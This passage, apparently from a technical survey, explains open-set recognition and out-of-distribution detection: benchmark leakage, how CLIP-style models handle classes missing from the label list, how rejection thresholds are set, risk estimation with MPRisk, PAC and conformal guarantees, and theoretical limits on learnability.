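Faults in a benchmark can also make rejection too easy. Zhang and colleagues exclude a resized version of the LSUN scenes because the resizing left obvious artefacts, which a detector can recognise without any information about classes. Wang and colleagues used it, but leaving it out lowers their cross-entropy averages only from 0.934 to 0.931 for the MSP and from 0.944 to 0.940 for the largest logit, so it does not account for their result. ImageNet-O, by contrast, is biased against the MSP, because its creators selected images that received a high MSP from a ResNet-50.

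Training and tuning can also leak information about the test unknowns. Some researchers chose settings using the same unknowns they later used for testing. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers shared categories with the test unknowns. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this turned part of the task into ordinary supervised classification.

### A list of class names is still a closed set

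Unknown classes remain a problem for vision-language models, even though these models learn from internet-scale collections of images and text that cover most everyday objects. CLIP, for example, turns the image and each candidate label, such as "dog", into vectors, then picks the label whose vector is most similar to the image's. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, point out that somebody must still supply the list of labels. If the list contains only "dog", "frog" and "bird", the model has to give a raccoon one of those names, even if its training data included thousands of raccoons. An unknown class here is one missing from the list, whether or not it appeared in the training data.

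Their test runs the model on every ImageNet image twice. In the first run, the model chooses from all 1,000 class names. In the second, the correct name is removed, so any label the model gives is wrong. The system should accept the correct predictions from the first run and reject every prediction from the second. This is hard because removing one dog breed, for example, leaves many similar breeds on the list.

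All six classifiers did poorly at rejecting images whose class was missing. With softmax thresholds that kept 95% of each model's correct predictions, CLIP accepted about 69% of these images, and LanguageBind, the most accurate of the six, accepted about 62%. These shares are calculated from the precision that Miller and colleagues report. To limit such errors to 5% of accepted predictions, each model had to reject nearly 90% or more of its correct predictions.

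The maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated the two groups better than the raw similarity to the best label, with AUROCs of 0.797 and 0.722 for CLIP. The largest logit usually does better than the MSP, so this result is the reverse of the usual one. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the image vector, so the raw score lacks information that often makes the largest logit useful.

Listing every noun in the dictionary would probably not close the gap. When Miller and colleagues added related names from WordNet to the ImageNet list, both accuracy and rejection got worse as the list grew, because each new name is another label the model can wrongly choose. They also tried nonsense words such as "braxl" as labels for anything unknown. With 2,500 of these words, the model ImageBind gave real class names to 22,872 of the 50,000 images whose class was missing from the list, down from all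 50,000, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.4%.

Across the six classifiers, higher accuracy correlated with better rejection, as Vaze and colleagues had found for ordinary networks. There was no such correlation among seven object detectors. ViLD had the best detection performance but was among the worst at separating correct detections from unlisted objects.

Pretrained features can still help. Zhang and colleagues compared three classifiers with the same vision-transformer architecture. A simple classifier on top of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, beat ordinary supervised training on both near and far unknowns. CLIP was much better on far unknowns but had mixed results on near ones. In later tests, CLIP did well in *Open Horizons*, but DINOv2 accepted many unknown aircraft.

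Pretraining also creates a new way for unknown classes to leak into a test. Few studies can check for this, but the EEG study could. Its pretraining data included unlabelled recordings from 30 of the 206 patients, including one of the 17 with an unknown seizure type, but none from the sessions in which those 17 had their seizures.

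## How the threshold is set and what it can promise

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. Whoever sets it usually has many examples from the known classes and none from the unknown classes the system will receive. Every method of choosing a threshold therefore relies on some assumption about unseen inputs.

### Choosing a threshold

The simplest procedure fixes the acceptance rate on known validation images. To accept 95% of known inputs, one sorts the validation scores and sets the threshold just above the lowest 5%. FPR95 uses the same threshold. The procedure assumes that future known inputs will score like the validation images. Training images are a poor substitute because a network usually gives them higher scores than new images of the same classes, so a threshold based on them would reject more than 5% of the new images. The procedure assumes nothing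 about unknown inputs and gives no information about how many of them the system will accept.

A second approach treats some known classes as unknown while choosing the threshold, as in the cross-class validation used for Nearest Non-Outlier. This assumes that the held-out classes are about as hard to reject as the real unknowns. If the held-out class is frogs, which are easy to tell from dogs, a lenient threshold may look safe, and the system will then accept raccoons as dogs. The network also has to be trained without the held-out classes, or it will already have learned features for them. Since the final network trains on all the known classes, its scores may differ from those used to choose the threshold.

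Tuning the threshold on known unknowns avoids setting aside known classes, but it also assumes that the known unknowns resemble the real ones. It can fail when they differ, as may have happened with the Extreme Value Machine on Bisgin and colleagues' distant unknowns.

Thresholds can also differ between classes. In their study of radio transmitters, Wang and colleagues score a signal by the gap between its two smallest squared distances to the prototypes. For each known device, they compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of this gap over the validation signals that the network classified correctly, and set the threshold at

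$$\tau = \mu - \kappa\sigma$$

They use $\kappa = 1$ and suggest a larger value to accept more known signals. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, $\kappa = 1$ would reject about 16% of the correctly classified signals. For an arbitrary distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the share could be as high as 50%. Using a quantile for each class would avoid this dependence on shape, but it needs enough validation examples in every class.

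With these thresholds, the system labelled 84.4% of known signals correctly and rejected 94.8% of unknown ones, compared with about 90% for both when Wang and colleagues fixed the accuracy in advance. The system made more errors on known signals but fewer on unknown ones, so the comparison does not show that a separate threshold for each class works better than a common one.

### A small change in the threshold

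The choice can matter as much as the choice of score. Shi, Qi and colleagues (2025) built *ProtoConNet*, an image classifier that learns from only four training images per class. It compares an image's features with the prototype of the predicted class and applies a threshold to decide whether the class is known. The known classes include dogs, foods and household objects, and the unknown ones are 29 categories of car. Accuracy on the unknown classes changed as follows:

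| Threshold | 0.0021 | 0.0022 | 0.0023 | 0.0024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unknown classes | 86.03% | 82.66% | 78.73% | 74.71% |

Raising the threshold by a seventh lowered accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. Shi and colleagues explain that a higher threshold makes the system mistake more unknown images for known ones. A threshold on distance would have this effect, but they describe the score as a cosine similarity and give contradictory rules for which side of the threshold counts as unknown.

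Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed, and overall accuracy fell only slightly. This stability may not carry over to other systems. *ProtoConNet* passes rejected images to CLIP to classify, so a wrongly rejected image of a dog can still get the correct label. In an ordinary open-set system, that rejection would count as an error.

### How common are the unknowns?

Even a known false positive rate is not enough to work out how far to trust an accepted label. Suppose a system accepts 95% of known inputs and 40% of unknown ones. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is unknown, the unknown share of accepted inputs is

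$$\frac{0.40\,\pi}{0.40\,\pi + 0.95\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Unknown share of all inputs | Unknown share of accepted inputs | Unknown share of rejected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 50% | 30% | 92% |

When unknowns are rare, almost all accepted inputs belong to known classes, but so do about nine in ten rejected inputs. When half of all inputs come from unknown classes, so do nearly a third of the accepted inputs, even with the same classifier and threshold.

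The best threshold also depends on $\pi$. Suppose a stricter threshold accepts 80% of known inputs and 10% of unknown ones, and all accepted known inputs get the right label. With equal numbers of known and unknown inputs, the stricter threshold handles 85% of them correctly, compared with 77.5% for the lenient one. If only 1% are unknown, the stricter threshold handles 80% correctly and the lenient one 95%. Choosing a threshold by its accuracy on a validation set therefore assumes that the proportion of unknown inputs will be the same in use. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, which may be wrong if accepting a stranger's face is worse than turning away an employee.

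### Estimating the risk of a decision

One response is to keep the threshold and estimate which of its decisions are likely to be wrong, so that a person can check them. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, describe a simple measure, which is the distance between the score and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.60, a score of 0.62 is less reliable by this measure than one of 0.90. But a husky that scores 0.90 for both "dog" and "wolf" would also count as reliable, even though the choice between the two labels is a guess.

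Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, include the frequency of unknown inputs in the estimate. Their method, MPRisk, starts from a prior probability $\beta$ that an input is unknown. If $k$ is the average density of the known classes at the input's features and $u$ is the density of unknown inputs there, the probability that the input is unknown is

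$$P_0 = \frac{\beta u}{\beta u + (1-\beta)k}$$

If the features are ten times as likely under the known classes as under the unknown ones, $P_0$ is 0.1% for $\beta = 0.01$, 9% for $\beta = 0.5$ and 47% for $\beta = 0.9$. The density $u$ is based on the doubtful assumption that the directions of unknown feature vectors are uniformly spread, as is Sharma and Mourya's false acceptance bound.

MPRisk then counts only the errors that the system's decision makes possible. Suppose the system accepts an image as a dog, and the probabilities are 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for wolf and 0.1 for unknown. The risk of false acceptance is 0.1 and the risk of misidentification is 0.2. If the system rejects an image with $P_0 = 0.8$, the risk of false rejection is 0.2. If all errors are weighted equally, the risks for a decision add up to the probability that it is wrong, which is the quantity Chow's rule uses. A fourth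 term flags rejected images of poor quality, because a blurred image of a dog can land far from every prototype and get a $P_0$ close to 1.

Erlygin and colleagues combined the four terms with weights tuned on validation errors. They measured how well each score ranked wrong decisions ahead of correct ones for removal, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On a face benchmark, at a threshold that accepted 20% of strangers, MPRisk reached 0.91 and distance to the threshold reached 0.66. With equal weights, MPRisk reached only 0.31, so most of its success came from the tuning.

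The tuned score can also miss rare errors. On questions from Yahoo Answers, nearly all the validation errors were false rejections. The score detected those well, but its AUROC for detecting false acceptances was 0.20, far worse than chance. If unknown questions later became common, this system would give its false acceptances a low priority for review.

MPRisk includes no method for choosing the threshold or estimating how common unknowns are. Erlygin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 in every experiment and cite earlier evidence that the results are not sensitive to it. That is plausible for ranking, because changing $\beta$ does not change the order of inputs by $P_0$, only the balance with the other risks. But with $\beta$ at 0.5, the probabilities can still be badly wrong when 1% of inputs are unknown. Erlygin and colleagues also did not test what happens when errors are more or less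 serious in use than in validation.

### A guarantee from known data

A quantile of the validation scores gives an exact guarantee about known inputs, provided that future inputs are *exchangeable* with the validation ones. This means that every ordering of the old and new scores is equally likely, as when all of them are independent draws from the same distribution. If there are $n$ validation scores and the system rejects anything below the $k$-th lowest, then

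$$P(\text{reject a new known input}) \le \frac{k}{n+1}$$

The new input's score can fall below the $k$-th lowest validation score only if it is among the $k$ lowest of all $n+1$ scores. With 99 validation images and $k = 5$, the chance of this is at most 5%. This bound holds for any network and any score, even a useless one. Unlike the threshold corollary of Sharma and Mourya, it needs no assumption about how quickly high scores become rare.

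The 5% rejection rate is an average over possible validation sets. With only 99 validation images, the true rejection rate of a particular threshold typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. The 5% is also an average over the known classes, so a system could reject 1% of dogs, 1% of frogs and 13% of birds and still meet the target if the three were equally common. Exchangeability fails if the validation images are photographs and the new images of dogs are charcoal drawings.

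None of this limits false acceptance. The same threshold could reject every raccoon or accept every raccoon without changing a single validation score.

### A guarantee from unlabelled mixtures

Bounding the share of unknown inputs that a system misses requires some information about those inputs. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, get it from unlabelled data. Their example is a survey of freshwater insects, where a classifier is trained on certain species but new samples also contain others. Biologists may be able to estimate what share of a sample belongs to other species without identifying each insect.

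The method needs a clean sample of known inputs and an unlabelled sample in which a share $\alpha$ is unknown. An anomaly detector trained on the clean data gives every input a score, with higher scores for less familiar inputs. Let $F_0(x)$, $F_m(x)$ and $F_u(x)$ be the shares of known, mixed and unknown inputs that score at most $x$. The mixture contains only known and unknown inputs, so

$$F_m(x) = (1-\alpha)F_0(x) + \alpha F_u(x)$$

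and therefore

$$F_u(x) = \frac{F_m(x) - (1-\alpha)F_0(x)}{\alpha}$$

The algorithm needs no labelled unknowns. It estimates $F_0$ and $F_m$ from the two samples, computes $F_u$, and picks the highest threshold at which the estimated $F_u$ is at most $q$, the share of unknowns it may miss. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, and 80% of the clean sample and 72.5% of the mixture score below a threshold. Then $F_u$ is (0.725 − 0.9 × 0.8)/0.1, or 0.05. At this threshold, the system would detect 95% of the unknown insects and wrongly flag 20% of the known ones.

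Dividing by $\alpha$ also magnifies sampling error. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 in $F_m$ becomes an error of 0.1 in $F_u$. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system detects a share of at least $1-q-\varepsilon$ of unknown inputs if each sample contains more than

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

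inputs. With $q$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ all equal to 0.05, this guarantees detection of 90% of unknowns with 95% confidence. It takes about 7,900 inputs per sample if half the mixture is unknown, 315,000 if a tenth is, and 35 million if a hundredth is.

The theorem requires more data than the method needs in practice. In a simulation with half the mixture unknown and a detection target of 98%, samples of 10,000 gave an average detection rate of 97.9%. The theorem requires samples of about 450,000 to guarantee the rate that the method reached in 95 of 100 runs. However, the method failed on small samples with few unknowns. With 100 inputs per sample and 1% unknown, average detection was 71%.

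An upper bound on $\alpha$ is enough for the guarantee if unknown inputs tend to score higher than known ones, but a loose bound makes the algorithm flag more known inputs. If the insect survey used 0.2 instead of the true 0.1, the estimate of $F_u$ at the same threshold would be 0.425 instead of 0.05, so the algorithm would lower the threshold. In tests on six standard datasets, overestimating $\alpha$ by at most 0.01 raised detection by 0.01 to 0.05 but raised the share of known inputs flagged by up to 0.336. With the correct $\alpha$, that share ranged from 0.036 to 0.269.

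The guarantee holds no matter how bad the anomaly detector is, because a bad detector only causes more false alarms. It also holds if unknowns become more or less common after the threshold is set. But future unknowns must come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, so the guarantee doesn't cover a new species that arrives next year. Liu and colleagues also say that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary. The method therefore solves a somewhat easier problem than open-set recognition.

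### Learning bounds for the whole task

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, dispense with the mixture and use only known examples. They define the risk of a classifier $h$ as

$$R(h) = (1-\alpha)R_{\text{known}}(h) + \alpha R_{\text{unknown}}(h)$$

where $\alpha$ is now the weight given to unknown inputs. To estimate the second term, they scatter artificial points over the space and treat those in regions without known data as unknown. Their algorithm does this in the feature space of a trained classifier, with three artificial points for each training example, and then trains a network with an extra "unknown" output.

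Under their assumptions, the gap between the learned classifier's risk and the lowest possible risk shrinks at a rate close to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of training examples $n$ grows, about as fast as in ordinary classification. This rate excludes an error from regions where known data are rare but not absent. Regions where known data are rarer than a cut-off $\tau$ count as unknown. Lowering $\tau$ reduces this error but increases the constant that multiplies the rate.

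The crucial assumption is that some available classifier separates known from unknown inputs perfectly across the whole space. If raccoons and dogs share any features, no classifier can separate them perfectly. Without this assumption, Fang and colleagues still have a bound, but it includes the difference between the real unknowns and the artificial ones, which more known data does not reduce.

They tested the rate on two crescent-shaped classes in the plane, and accuracy approached 100% with 15,000 training examples. This was an easy case, because the unknown inputs were uniformly scattered, much like the artificial ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and LSUN scenes as the unknowns, the method's F-measure was about 0.84, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method. With ImageNet photographs as the unknowns, it was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the best earlier method.

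### When detection cannot be learned

If known and unknown inputs overlap, known data alone may not determine the right decision. Suppose 20% of dogs and 60% of raccoons land in the same small region of feature space, where nothing distinguishes them, and all the others are easy to separate. The system can accept the region and get 60% of raccoons wrong, or reject it and get 20% of dogs wrong:

| Raccoons' share of all inputs | Error if the system accepts the region | Error if it rejects the region |
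|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 19.8% |
| 90% | 54% | 2% |

Accepting is far better in the first case and rejecting in the second. But the training data are the same in both cases and contain only dogs, so a learning algorithm cannot distinguish them, even with infinitely many photographs of dogs.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) turns this idea into a necessary condition. When the share of unknowns can vary, detection is learnable only if the lowest achievable overall risk equals the weighted sum of the lowest risks on known and unknown inputs taken separately. In the example, accepting the region gives no errors on dogs and rejecting it gives none on raccoons, so the weighted sum is zero. But the lowest overall risk is 0.6% when raccoons make up 1% of inputs, so detection is not learnable. The bound on $\alpha$ and the unlabelled mixture give Liu and colleagues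 the kind of information that is missing here.

The same work proves a stricter condition for one family of problems, where detection is learnable only if the available classifiers include every possible classifier, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. If any other classifier is missing, one can construct a problem on which all the rest fail. This is a worst-case result, and a real detector does not have to succeed on every conceivable combination of known and unknown classes.

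Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that such results are too pessimistic given how well detectors work in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which in learning theory broadly requires one sample size to suffice for every problem, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the sample size depend on the problem. They show that several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and give algorithms and sample sizes for the learnable cases. This requirement is less useful to someone setting a threshold, who may not know whether the sample is large enough. It also does not help with the example of dogs and raccoons, where no sample size is enough.

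### Probability and volume

The artificial points of Fang and colleagues connect these results to open-space risk. The points are spread evenly over the empty part of the space, so the share of them that a classifier accepts is the share of empty volume it accepts. If that share is zero, the false positive rate is also zero, provided the unknown inputs fall only in the empty part and are not concentrated on isolated points or lines.

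A small share gives no such assurance, because volume alone does not limit the false positive rate. If the classifier accepts a thin strip of empty space around the dogs, more training data would eventually make the strip too thin to contain many raccoons, but the amount needed depends on where the raccoons are. Fang and colleagues use a definition of learnability that lets the required sample size depend on the distribution of the unknown inputs.

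Suppose a distance rule in the plane accepts everything within 3 units of the dog prototype. Its accepted area is about 28 square units, whatever the data look like. Validation photographs might show that it rejects about 5% of dogs, a rate that should hold as long as future dogs resemble those in the photographs. An unlabelled mixture with a known share of raccoons might show that it also rejects 90% of raccoons. If foxes then replace the raccoons, the area and the rejection rate for dogs stay the same, but the 90% rejection rate no longer applies.
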